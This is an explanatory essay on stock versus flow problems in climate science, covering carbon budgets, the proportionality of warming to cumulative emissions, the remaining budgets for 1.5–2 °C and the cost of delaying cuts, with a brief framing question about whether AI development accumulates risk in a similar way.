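# Carbon budgets, the cost of delay, and whether AI risk accumulates in the same way

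## What separates a stock problem from a flow problem?

The harm from a stock problem depends on an accumulated amount that persists after people stop adding to it. The harm from a flow problem depends on the current rate of an activity and fades soon after the activity stops. Warming from carbon dioxide is the best-known stock problem. Each year of emissions adds to a total that stays for centuries, so delaying cuts by a year adds carbon dioxide that later cuts do not remove. Traffic noise is a nearly pure flow problem, because closing a road makes the street quiet that evening, however long the road had been open.

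The difference between a stock problem and a flow problem matters greatly for deciding when to act. Climate scientists used it to develop carbon budgets, which are fixed allowances of carbon dioxide that the world can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. The distinction is much less settled for artificial intelligence. Companies add computer chips, improve their methods and release copies of trained models every year, and it is not obvious which of these additions, if any, behaves like carbon dioxide in the air.

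### A bathtub and an equation

A bathtub is the usual picture of stocks and flows. In the version used by the Grantham Research Institute, a climate policy centre at the London School of Economics, the tub is the atmosphere, the water is the greenhouse gas in it, the taps are human emissions, and the slow drain is the oceans and plants that remove gas from the air. The water is the stock, an amount measured at a single moment, in litres or tonnes. The flows through the taps and drain are rates, in litres per minute or tonnes per year. The level rises whenever the taps add water faster than the drain removes it, so it keeps rising even as somebody turns the taps down, until the two rates are equal.

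One more quantity completes the picture. The lifetime is the average time that a unit of water spends in the tub before it drains. If the drain takes a fixed share of the water each year, the lifetime is one divided by that share, so a drain that takes a twelfth of the water each year gives a lifetime of 12 years. Put together:

dS/dt = E − S/τ

Here S is the stock, E is the emissions per year, and τ (tau) is the lifetime. The left side is the yearly change in the stock, and S/τ is the yearly removal. If nothing is ever removed, τ is infinite, the removal term is zero, and the stock is the sum of all past emissions.

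Suppose an activity emits 10 units a year and runs one year longer than necessary. If nothing removes the emissions, the 10 extra units remain permanently. If the emissions have a 12-year lifetime, 10e^(−t/12) of those same units remain after t years, which is 3.7 units after 12 years, 1.4 after 24 and about 0.16 after 50.

Now let the activity run on at 10 units a year. With no removal the stock grows by 10 every year, without limit. With a 12-year lifetime it grows only until the drain also takes out 10 units a year, which happens when S/τ equals E, or S = Eτ. That is 120 units, and there it stays. A lifetime of 109 years puts the ceiling at 1,090 units, but the stock takes centuries to get there:

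| Years at 10 units a year | No removal | 109-year lifetime | 12-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 114 | 76 |
| 50 | 500 | 401 | 118 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 654 | 120 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1,079 | 120 |

If emissions are halved, the stock with the 12-year lifetime falls towards 60 units without any cleanup, while the stock with no removal keeps growing, but half as fast. After the first year of emissions, the stock with no removal is at 10 units and the other is at 9.6, which is too close to tell a stock problem from a flow problem by watching the level. Telling them apart requires waiting longer, changing the emissions to see how the level responds, or knowing something about how the stock is removed.

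Because emissions accumulate, the path to a target also matters, not just whether the target is met. The Canadian Climate Institute's *Taking stock* calls climate change "a stock problem, not a flow problem," and compares two paths that reach the same level of yearly emissions after emitting very different totals. As a hypothetical example, a country that cuts from 10 units a year to zero in a straight line over 20 years emits 100 units. A country that holds at 10 for 15 years and then cuts to zero in a straight line over the next five emits 175. Both hit the target in year 20, but if nothing drains from the stock, the second country's extra 75 units remain.

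A single year of lower emissions does little to limit the cumulative total. According to LSE's figures, global carbon dioxide emissions fell 5.2% in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy, and rose 6% the next year. The cumulative total still grew in 2020, by about 95% as much as in 2019.

### Carbon dioxide, methane and what lies between

Carbon dioxide behaves much like the stock that never drains, even though forests and oceans remove some of it. *Knowing how and knowing when* (Sterner, Adawi and colleagues, 2019) puts emissions at about 36 billion tonnes a year and this uptake at about 18 billion. Halving emissions would not hold the level steady for good, although a literal reading of the bathtub suggests it would. Much of the uptake is the oceans and the land still responding to past emissions, so it weakens as emissions fall rather than staying a fixed share of what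 is in the air. To keep the level steady, emissions have to fall to match the uptake and then keep falling with it. Part of each tonne also stays in the air for thousands of years. No single τ describes all this, and the IPCC (2021), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, leaves the lifetime blank for carbon dioxide in its list of greenhouse gases.

For warming, the more useful stock is the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted, because temperature follows that total closely. Theory and models predict that global temperature would essentially stop rising once carbon dioxide emissions stopped, according to *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss*, a paper on oxygen in the sea. Temperature would then stay roughly level for decades to centuries, so the warming already caused would not go away. People are still adding to the total quickly. Climate Change Tracker's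 *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts emissions for 2025 at 38.1 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, a record, and 4.1 billion from changes in land use.

Methane, whose sources include cattle, rice fields and leaking gas pipes, is the flow-like gas. Chemical reactions in the air destroy it, and the IPCC gives it a lifetime of 11.8 ± 1.8 years, so the 12-year column above approximates methane. Skeptical Science's *A “controversial” methane metric?* explains that warming from methane levels off if methane emissions level off and falls if they fall. Warming from carbon dioxide stops growing only when net emissions reach zero. A herd of cattle that has stayed the same size for fifty years sustains a roughly constant amount of warming, while a coal plant run at constant output over the same period has added to warming every year.

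This makes it difficult to count methane and carbon dioxide in a single unit. The common method multiplies each tonne of methane by a fixed number, but Lynch, Cain and colleagues argue that such single factors can mislead. They describe an alternative where the carbon dioxide equivalent of methane depends mainly on changes in the rate of methane emissions. A permanent rise in the emission rate of a flow-like gas then resembles a one-off addition to the carbon dioxide total. Stopping warming requires action on both kinds of gas, but to different degrees. *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks* (Allen, Frame and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely shared expectation that warming would stop if carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero and emissions of the other gases were declining.

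"Stock" and "flow" are two ends of a scale. A problem's place on it depends on how long whatever accumulates lasts, compared with the period that matters to the decision-maker. Nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that comes largely from fertilizer, has a lifetime of about 109 years by the IPCC's estimate. Ten years after a release, 91% of it is still in the air, so for a government with a ten-year plan it is a stock. After 500 years only 1% remains, so over that period it is closer to a flow. Even methane is a stock to someone who cares only about next year, since 92% of what people emit today will still be in the air then. Climate policy looks decades to centuries ahead, and over that period carbon dioxide acts as a stock and methane more as a flow. For a problem where the stakes change faster, the dividing line could be a lifetime of a few months.

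Stopping a flow problem quickly ends the source of new harm, but the harm already done may not heal. A loud concert is a flow problem because the noise ends with the music, yet some of the audience may go home with permanent hearing loss. Some damage also keeps growing after its cause has levelled off. *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss* makes this point about the sea, and warns against assuming that stable temperatures would automatically stop climate damage from increasing. A flow problem can therefore be serious, and delay in stopping it can still do harm.

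### How people misjudge accumulation

Well-educated people often get this wrong, even though it takes only subtraction. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students read a short text taken from an IPCC summary and looked at a graph of carbon dioxide in the air, which in a typical version rose gradually to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. They then had to sketch the paths of emissions and removal that would produce that curve. Emissions were about twice removal at the time, so a correct sketch had to bring the two lines together.

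Eighty-four percent of the students gave answers that contradicted the bathtub arithmetic, keeping emissions above removal while expecting the concentration to hold steady. A common error was to give emissions the same shape as the concentration, rising and then flat, which psychologists call pattern matching. Students who chose among seven written answers did about as badly, so poor drawing skill doesn't explain the errors.

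People who wrongly believe that atmospheric carbon dioxide stops rising as soon as emissions stop growing may think it safe to wait and see whether climate change does serious harm before cutting emissions. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that low public support for cutting emissions might be due more to this misconception than to people caring little about the future or doubting the risks.

Studies have repeatedly found this error. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (Xie, Hurlstone and Walker, 2018) reports success rates of 6% to 44% in earlier studies of the climate task. People make the same error outside climate. *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* reports a series of experiments on simple stocks and flows in which participants did poorly, and trouble reading graphs, unfamiliar subject matter and lack of motivation did not explain the results. *Does Analytical Thinking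 Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* found the same error among 400 participants who had to work out how many people were in a department store from the rates at which customers entered and left.

How to interpret the error is more open to dispute. Sterner and colleagues gave a version of the climate task to 214 people on an online sustainability course. Only 21% chose the right graph, while about 45% chose the one in which emissions simply level off. Some participants were then asked directly how emissions and uptake must relate for the amount in the air to stop rising. In that group, the share of correct answers rose from 26% on the graph to 54% on the direct question. In another group, which was asked the same question about a bathtub, it rose from 17% to 70%. Many people therefore know the rule but don't see that it applies to the graph. A group that only read an explanation of the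 bathtub showed no significant improvement when it tried the graph again. Some participants erred in the cautious direction, reasoning that emissions must drop below uptake to make up for past emissions before the level could settle.

Discussion seems to help more. Xie and colleagues asked 141 students and staff at the University of Western Australia to choose among four graphs, and 44% chose correctly on their own. After ten minutes of online discussion, 15 of the 20 groups of four chose the correct graph, while people who spent that time thinking alone did no better than before. The gain was large, but only 20 groups took part in the discussion, and choosing a graph is easier than drawing one.

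There is much less evidence that the error leads people to support waiting. Xie and colleagues also asked about policy, and people's scores on the task did not reliably predict their answers. This was a weak test because nobody in the sample favoured waiting. Sterner and colleagues had a similar problem, because 93% of those who answered their policy question wanted strong action now. Their result does show that people can want strong action without passing the bathtub test.

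The largest study, *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018), surveyed 2,042 people before and after they played delegates at a simulated United Nations climate negotiation, in which a computer model showed what their pledges would do. Participants gained both knowledge and a sense of urgency, but only the gains in urgency were associated with a stronger intention to act. This counts against the 2007 suggestion but does not refute it, because the measure of knowledge covered more than accumulation. The safer reading is that people often misjudge how stocks behave, and that correcting them may not change what they want done.

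For AI, the question is what, if anything, accumulates during development, and whether it lasts once development slows or stops. If something accumulates, the harm may depend on how much of it there is, or only on what people and AI systems are doing at the time.

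## How do total emissions set warming, and how much carbon budget is left?

Carbon dioxide emissions add up over time, and climate scientists know roughly how much warming each tonne causes. Every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, a ratio called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, according to the IPCC, and roughly 250 billion more from 2020 to 2025. Multiplying the total by the TCRE gives about 1.2 °C of warming from carbon dioxide alone.

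The same arithmetic can convert a temperature limit into a total amount of carbon dioxide. The remaining carbon budget is the part of that total that people have not yet emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, or about three years of emissions at the current rate. The physics is less simple than the arithmetic, and the 130 billion tonne figure is much less certain than it looks.

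### Why warming follows the running total

It isn't obvious that warming should keep in step with total emissions. Only part of each tonne stays in the air, and the gas in the air then warms the surface by an amount that depends on how much is already there. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, a comparison of climate models, write the TCRE as the product of two ratios:

TCRE = (warming ÷ extra carbon in the air) × (extra carbon in the air ÷ carbon emitted)

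As emissions accumulate, the warming per tonne of CO2 in the air falls, but the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air rises, so the warming per tonne emitted changes little.

The warming per tonne falls because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, the heat that the Earth gives off, only at certain wavelengths. At the centre of its main absorption band, the gas already absorbs nearly everything. Extra gas acts mostly at the edges of the band, where absorption is weak, and each doubling of the concentration widens the band by about the same amount. The trapped heat therefore grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), an annual account of where carbon comes from and where it goes, puts this year's concentration at 427.7 parts per million, up from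 around 278 in 1750. At today's level, one more part per million traps only about 65% as much heat as it would have in 1750.

The share of emissions that stays in the air rises because uptake by the oceans and land does not keep pace with emissions. Seawater takes in carbon dioxide largely by reacting it with carbonate ions, so it can absorb less as the carbonate is used up. Warmer water also holds less gas. On land, extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, but the benefit tapers off, while heat and drought kill trees and speed up decay in the soil. From 2016 to 2025, the oceans took up 27% of emissions and the land 22%, according to the annual account led by Friedlingstein (2026). Models suggest that climate change and natural variability reduced the ocean uptake by 8% and the land uptake by 19%.

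The share of emitted carbon that stays in the air also varies widely from year to year. Based on the figures in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, it was about 38% in 2025. It was around 70% in 2024, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had weakened the uptake on land. The running total of emissions doesn't swing like this, but anyone judging progress by the yearly rise in concentration would have seen a huge improvement in 2025, even though emissions went up.

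A rough calculation shows how much offsetting is needed to keep warming proportional to total emissions. Suppose people emit 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and half of it stays in the air. Each part per million of carbon dioxide in the air weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so the concentration rises from 278 to 470 parts per million. If people then emit another 3,000 billion tonnes and half stays again, the concentration reaches 662. Because the heat trapped rises with the logarithm of the concentration, the second batch traps only 65% as much extra heat as the first. For the second batch to trap as much as the first, the air would have to hold 67% of all emissions by the end instead of 50%.

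In climate models the share does rise with the total, though probably not by that much. The ocean's uptake of heat makes up much of the difference. Cold deep water absorbs heat from the surface, which limits warming there. As the deep water warms, it absorbs less, so the same amount of trapped heat raises the surface temperature more.

These effects nearly balance over the range of total emissions that matters for present policy, but no law of physics requires them to. Sanderson and colleagues note that some models depart from the straight line at higher totals. In several of the models they compared, the land's uptake of carbon stopped growing partway through the run. The rule is a good approximation for the next few thousand billion tonnes, but it would be unwise to rely on it much beyond that.

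### What happens after emissions stop

The zero emissions commitment is the further warming or cooling that follows once carbon dioxide emissions stop. The best estimate is close to zero, which makes a carbon budget much more useful than it would be if the planet kept warming for centuries afterwards.

The ocean warms slowly, so if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air stayed at today's level, temperatures would keep rising for centuries while the ocean caught up. This is what people often mean by warming "in the pipeline." But the concentration would stay at that level only if emissions continued. If emissions stopped, it would fall, and the air would trap less heat, which would roughly cancel the delayed warming. The two effects are similar in size partly because the same slow mixing of surface water into the deep ocean carries both heat and carbon downwards.

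Modellers write ZEC50 for the temperature change 50 years after emissions stop. In an earlier comparison, they cut emissions off abruptly once each model had emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Some of the models then warmed further and others cooled. Sanderson and colleagues also give a rough formula for the size of the effect over the first few decades:

ZEC after H years = total emissions × TCRE × RAZE × H

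RAZE, the "rate of adjustment to zero emissions," is the fraction by which carbon dioxide's warming grows or shrinks each year after emissions stop. Suppose carbon dioxide has caused 1.2 °C of warming by then and the rate is plus 0.1% a year. Fifty years later the planet would be 0.06 °C warmer, about as much warming as three years of emissions at today's rate add. Because the rate is a fraction of existing warming, the later warming or cooling is larger when carbon dioxide has already caused more warming.

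### The papers of 2009

Sanderson and colleagues trace the straight-line rule to three papers published in 2009, by teams led by Myles Allen, Damon Matthews and Kirsten Zickfeld. A fourth paper from that year, by Malte Meinshausen and colleagues, put probabilities on a budget for 2 °C. Some of these papers measure emissions in tonnes of carbon, not carbon dioxide. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their trillion tonnes of carbon is about 3,670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

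In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Allen's team ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle under a broad range of emission paths, with settings that fitted past observations and the results of larger models. Emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon gave a most likely peak warming of about 2 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. When the carbon was emitted barely affected the peak.

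In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, Matthews and colleagues found that warming per tonne emitted hardly depended on the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide or on how fast it was rising. From observations, they estimated 1.0 to 2.1 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, or 0.27 to 0.57 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The value used today, 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, is well within that range.

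In *Setting cumulative emissions targets to reduce the risk of dangerous climate change*, Zickfeld and colleagues calculated how much carbon could be emitted for a given temperature target. For at least a two-in-three chance of stabilizing at 2 °C, their middle estimate was 590 billion tonnes of carbon after 2000, with a range of 200 to 950. This allowance did not depend on the path to stabilization. In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25% chance of exceeding 2 °C, and 1,440 billion tonnes would give a 50% chance.

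All of these ranges were too wide to give a precise carbon allowance in 2009. The papers did establish that warming depends much more on total emissions than on their timing. Most of the evidence came from models, which could have shared an error, but this is less likely now that later work has found the same relationship in the observed record.

### A test with constant emissions

For years the standard way to measure the TCRE has been a model run in which the concentration of carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. After about 70 years, when the concentration has doubled, modellers divide the warming by the total emissions. This has two drawbacks. Modellers set the concentration and work out afterwards which emissions would have produced it, so every model has a different emission history. The implied emissions also grow throughout the run, and by year 70 they are far above real emissions, which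 have been fairly flat since about 2012.

Sanderson and colleagues set the emissions instead. Each model started from a stable pre-industrial climate and received 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, close to the 11.7 billion that people emitted in 2025. After 100 years the total reached 1,000 billion tonnes. The average warming over years 90 to 110 gave the TCRE directly, with the averaging there to smooth out natural ups and downs. In a separate run the modellers cut emissions to zero at year 100 and followed the climate for another 220 years. (A third run took the carbon back out of the air.)

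The study included ten models. Eight were Earth system models from the latest generation then available, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle together. The team also ran three much simpler models about a thousand times each, with varied settings.

Across the Earth system models, the TCRE ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or 0.30 to 0.66 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Constant emissions gave a TCRE about 0.1 °C lower per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon than the older method. The zero emissions commitment after 50 years was also about 30% closer to zero on average, whether a model warmed or cooled. This is probably because the older runs concentrate their emissions in the final decades, leaving more of the response unfinished when emissions stop.

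This supports the budget idea, because the rule holds better under emissions that resemble real ones. But it does little to settle how steep the line is. The models still differ by a factor of two, about as much as the IPCC's likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. Each Earth system model also ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences between them are due to chance. No government is going to end all emissions overnight, so the paper proposes a further experiment in which emissions decline over 50 years and then stay at zero, which would be closer to what countries say they intend.

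### From a temperature limit to 130 billion tonnes

Forster and colleagues update the IPCC's main climate figures every year, using the IPCC's own methods. Their calculation of the remaining budget fits on one line:

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases) ÷ TCRE − emissions already made − feedbacks

Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, compared with 1850–1900. Allowing another 0.10 °C for human emissions other than carbon dioxide leaves 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide under a 1.5 °C limit. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the remaining budget is about 360 billion tonnes.

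Because 1.24 °C is a ten-year average, this allowance starts in the middle of the decade. Forster and colleagues subtract the 213 billion tonnes people emitted between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 billion for feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. The method also includes the zero emissions commitment, but its central value is about zero, so it doesn't reduce the budget.

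Subtracting 220 from 360 gives 140 billion tonnes, but the published figure is 130 billion because of rounding. A hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 billion tonnes in this calculation, so temperatures given to two decimal places can't determine the budget to the nearest 10 billion. At 42 billion tonnes of emissions a year, a budget of 130 billion tonnes lasts a little over three years from the start of 2026.

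Planners who want better than even odds have less to work with:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

The budgets are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, counted from the start of 2026. The chances reflect only uncertainty in the TCRE. The 83% row is roughly what the formula gives for a TCRE of about 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, near the top of the IPCC's likely range. In that row, the budget for 1.5 °C was 30 billion tonnes, which at this year's rate of emissions ran out by September.

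For an even chance of limiting warming to 2 °C, the budget is 1,050 billion tonnes, or 25 years of emissions at the current rate. Dividing the extra half a degree by the TCRE gives about 1,110 billion tonnes, and adding that to the 1.5 °C budget would give 1,240 billion. The published figure is lower mainly because other gases contribute more warming, a little under 0.2 °C if inferred from the published budget, compared with 0.10 °C in the calculation for 1.5 °C. The scenarios behind the 2 °C budget cut methane by a median of 34% between 2020 and 2050, compared with 51% in those for 1.5 °C.

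The carbon budget for 1.5 °C runs out in early 2029, but at the recent pace of 0.27 °C a decade, human-caused warming would rise from 1.37 °C in 2025 to 1.5 °C around 2030. The dates differ partly because the budget allows for future warming from gases other than CO2.

### How firm the number is

The largest assumption behind the 130 billion tonnes is that emissions of gases the budget doesn't count will fall between 2020 and 2050, methane by about half and nitrous oxide by about a fifth. Forster and colleagues find that, depending on how those cuts go, the budget could be higher or lower by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the whole 1.5 °C budget. If progress on methane is poor, the world had already emitted too much carbon dioxide before 2026 began to have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The same 200 billion tonnes is only a fifth of the 2 °C budget, so that budget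 is less uncertain in proportion to its size.

Some air pollution cools the planet. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight. By 2025 greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6 °C of warming, but aerosols and other human influences offset part of it. Aerosols are a flow in this report's sense, since they wash out of the air within days or weeks, so their cooling soon fades when power stations close or fit filters. IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), the short version of the same annual update, reports that falling sulphur emissions are already exposing some of the warming that had been offset. It still recommends cleaning up the pollution, because the damage to health far outweighs the benefit of the cooling.

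The budget calculation assumes that sulphur dioxide emissions will fall by about 78% by 2050, which is fairly safe. Most of the sulphur comes from the same fuels as the carbon dioxide, so a world that reaches net zero will have eliminated both. It is harder to estimate how much warming the loss of aerosols will reveal.

Even the warming so far is uncertain. The estimate of 1.24 °C has a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and an error of a tenth of a degree would shift the budget by 222 billion tonnes. When Forster and colleagues used the observed warming of 1.26 °C instead of only the human-caused part, the 1.5 °C budget fell from 130 to 100 billion tonnes.

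Then there is the zero emissions commitment. A central value near zero does not mean that the true value is zero, and Forster and colleagues ran a version with an uncertainty of 0.19 °C either way. They also averaged in a second climate model's estimate of the warming from other gases. The even-odds budget for 1.5 °C rose to 190 billion tonnes, but the spread around it became enormous:

| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | TCRE uncertainty only | With zero-emissions uncertainty and a second model |
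|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 130 | 190 |
| 67% | 80 | 0 |
| 83% | 30 | −220 |

A negative budget means that past emissions already commit the world to exceeding the limit, and that only removing carbon dioxide from the air could bring temperatures back below it. The wider spread is probably more realistic because it includes the uncertainty about warming after emissions stop, which the main table omits. Including it matters less for 2 °C, where the budget for an 83% chance of staying below the limit falls from 690 to 580 billion tonnes.

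The permafrost term is small, at 7 billion tonnes, but it covers only the feedbacks scientists can quantify. Forster and colleagues list "underrepresented" feedbacks among the reasons the safest budgets could turn out to be negative.

### Why the estimate keeps moving

In 2021 the IPCC estimated a budget of 500 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The estimate has since fallen by 370 billion tonnes. About 250 billion of that is what people emitted in the six years from the start of 2020. Updated models, in which aerosols had offset more warming than the IPCC thought, lowered the budget by about another 100 billion. Newer emission scenarios lowered it by about 10 billion, and higher than expected temperatures in recent years lowered it by a few tens of billions, according to Forster and colleagues. Emissions therefore account for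 roughly two-thirds of the fall, and revised estimates account for the rest.

Revisions can also increase the budget. The 1.5 °C budget was 130 billion tonnes in both the 2025 and 2026 updates, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that estimated human-caused warming rose by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Based on the TCRE, a year of emissions causes about 0.02 °C of warming, so a downward revision of that size to the temperature record would offset a year of emissions in the budget.

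Every tonne emitted still reduces the remaining budget. Without that year's 42 billion tonnes, the 2026 estimate would have been about 170 billion tonnes. A revision corrects our estimate of how large the budget was all along.

A newer estimate, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (10 November 2026), puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists the project's previous estimates as 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C, 525 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,055 billion for 2 °C. That 2 °C figure is almost identical to the 1,050 billion from Forster and colleagues.

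The gap between the 150 and 130 billion tonne budgets depends on the date each one starts from. If the 150 billion counts from the end of 2026, it is equivalent to about 193 billion from the start of that year, about 60 billion more than Forster and colleagues' estimate. If both count from the same date, the gap is 20 billion, less than six months of emissions. Either gap is small next to the 200 billion tonnes that depend on methane and other gases, so the two estimates don't really disagree.

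The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) adds that fires and forest damage in south-east Asia will more than offset the drop, raising total annual emissions from 42.8 billion tonnes to a record 43.3 billion. It also reports that the project has raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. Over five years that adds 1.5 billion tonnes, too little to matter here.

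By the end of December, people will have used about a third of the 130 billion tonnes that remained in January. The UN Environment Programme no longer thinks the world can stay below 1.5 °C. In October it called a temporary breach "inevitable," Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported.

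## What does a year of delay cost, and can it be undone?

If emissions stay at today's level, each year of delay in cutting them adds about 0.02 °C to eventual warming. That is too small to notice, but ten years of delay add about 0.2 °C, and the extra warming lasts for centuries unless people remove the carbon dioxide from the air. Undoing a single year of delay would mean removing about 42 billion tonnes. Methods other than growing forests currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year.

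### The cost in degrees

Stocker (2013), in *The closing door of climate targets*, worked out what the straight-line link between warming and total emissions implies for temperature targets. In his deliberately simple scenarios, which Skeptical Science's *Forks in the Road* explains, emissions grow until the world commits to cutting them, then fall by a fixed percentage every year.

Call current emissions E and the yearly rate of decline s. After t years of cuts, emissions are down to Ee^(−st), and adding up all the future years gives a total of E/s. At 42 billion tonnes a year and a 4% decline, that is 42 ÷ 0.04 = 1,050 billion tonnes still to come. Peak warming from carbon dioxide is then:

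peak warming = TCRE × (past emissions + E/s)

Now put off the cuts by a year. Past emissions grow by E. If yearly emissions are also growing at a rate r, the cuts start from a higher level, which adds rE/s to the future total. So:

cost of one year's delay = TCRE × E × (1 + r/s)

Mitigation delay sensitivity is the rise in peak warming for each year governments put off emission cuts, if the later cuts are no faster than the earlier ones would have been.

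In the early 2010s emissions were growing by about 2% a year, and a year of delay added about twice as much to peak warming as it does now. When emissions have grown at a steady rate for a long time, past emissions add up to roughly E/r, or annual emissions divided by the growth rate. Putting that into the two formulas shows that a year's delay raises peak warming by the same percentage as emissions grow, so 2% growth adds 0.04 °C to a 2 °C peak. Stocker gives the same rate in *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators*, where temperature targets have to rise by about 0.4 °C every ten years if effort stays constant.

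The TCRE does not appear in the shortcut, so the percentage by which delay raised peak warming did not depend on how sensitive the climate is. Someone who believed the TCRE was low could accept slower cuts for the same 2 °C peak, but each year of delay in starting them would still have raised the peak by 2%.

Emissions have since nearly levelled off. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over 2016–2025, according to Carbon Brief, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. If they are flat, r is zero and the cost of a year's delay is just the warming from that year's emissions: 0.45 × 42 ÷ 1,000, or 0.019 °C. The rate of the later cuts no longer matters, because the cuts start from the same level whenever they begin. It matters a lot if emissions are growing:

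| Growth during the delay | Later cuts of 1% a year | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 °C | 0.019 °C | 0.019 °C |
| 0.3% a year | 0.025 °C | 0.022 °C | 0.020 °C |
| 2% a year | 0.057 °C | 0.038 °C | 0.026 °C |

The old shortcut fails under these conditions because past emissions are about 2,640 billion tonnes, far less than the 14,000 billion that E/r now gives. The shortcut would put the extra warming from a year of delay at 0.3% of 2 °C, or 0.006 °C, which is less than a third of the real figure.

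The TCRE also matters again. Across the IPCC's likely range, a year's delay at flat emissions costs between 0.011 and 0.026 °C.

The delay sensitivity lets us compare action on carbon dioxide with action on other gases. Today, a permanent cut in methane emissions that lowered peak warming by 0.1 °C would offset about five years of delay on carbon dioxide, compared with two and a half in the early 2010s. The methane cut can be made only once, but each further year of delay on carbon dioxide raises peak warming again.

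### The cost against a fixed budget

The calculation above fixes the rate of the cuts and lets the temperature rise. A budget fixes the temperature limit instead, so the cuts have to get faster. If future emissions E/s must equal the remaining budget, then s is E divided by the budget, or one divided by the number of years the budget would last at current emissions.

At the start of 2026, the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 130 billion tonnes, or 3.1 years of emissions. To stay within it, emissions would have to fall at a rate of 32% a year (one divided by 3.1). After one more year at 42 billion tonnes, 2.1 years would be left and the required rate would be 48%, and after two it would be 91%.

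| Cuts begin at the start of | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| 2027 | 48% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| 2028 | 91% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| 2031 | Budget gone | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| 2036 | Budget gone | 53% | 6.7% |

These rates compound continuously, so at 91% a year about 40% of emissions are left after twelve months, not 9%. Emissions halve about every two years at 32%, every 17 months at 48% and every nine months at 91%. Because 2026 is almost over, the row for 2027 now applies.

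A year of emissions uses 4% of the remaining carbon budget for 2 °C and 32% of the budget for 1.5 °C, so a year of delay barely changes the task for 2 °C but makes the task for 1.5 °C about 50% harder. Each year of delay adds the same 0.019 °C of warming, but it matters far more when little of the budget is left.

The required rates also depend on the shape of the cuts. Under a fixed percentage decline, emissions never quite reach zero, and the long tail uses up part of the budget. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the budget for 1.5 °C would allow 6.2 years of cuts from the start of 2026, ending in early 2032. Starting a year later would leave 4.2 years, ending in early 2031. Each year of delay shortens the time available for cuts by two years, because the cuts start a year later and have to finish a year earlier.

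*Earth system commitments due to delayed mitigation* (Pfister and Stocker, 2016) treats 5% a year as the fastest that global emissions can practically fall, based on economic modelling from 2007. Clean energy has become much cheaper since then, so the limit may be higher today. But it took a pandemic to cut global emissions by 5% in 2020, and the drop lasted only a year. If 5% is the limit, an even chance of staying below 1.7 °C is already out of reach without carbon removal, and an even chance of staying below 2 °C will be out of reach from the start of 2031.

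### Seas and corals

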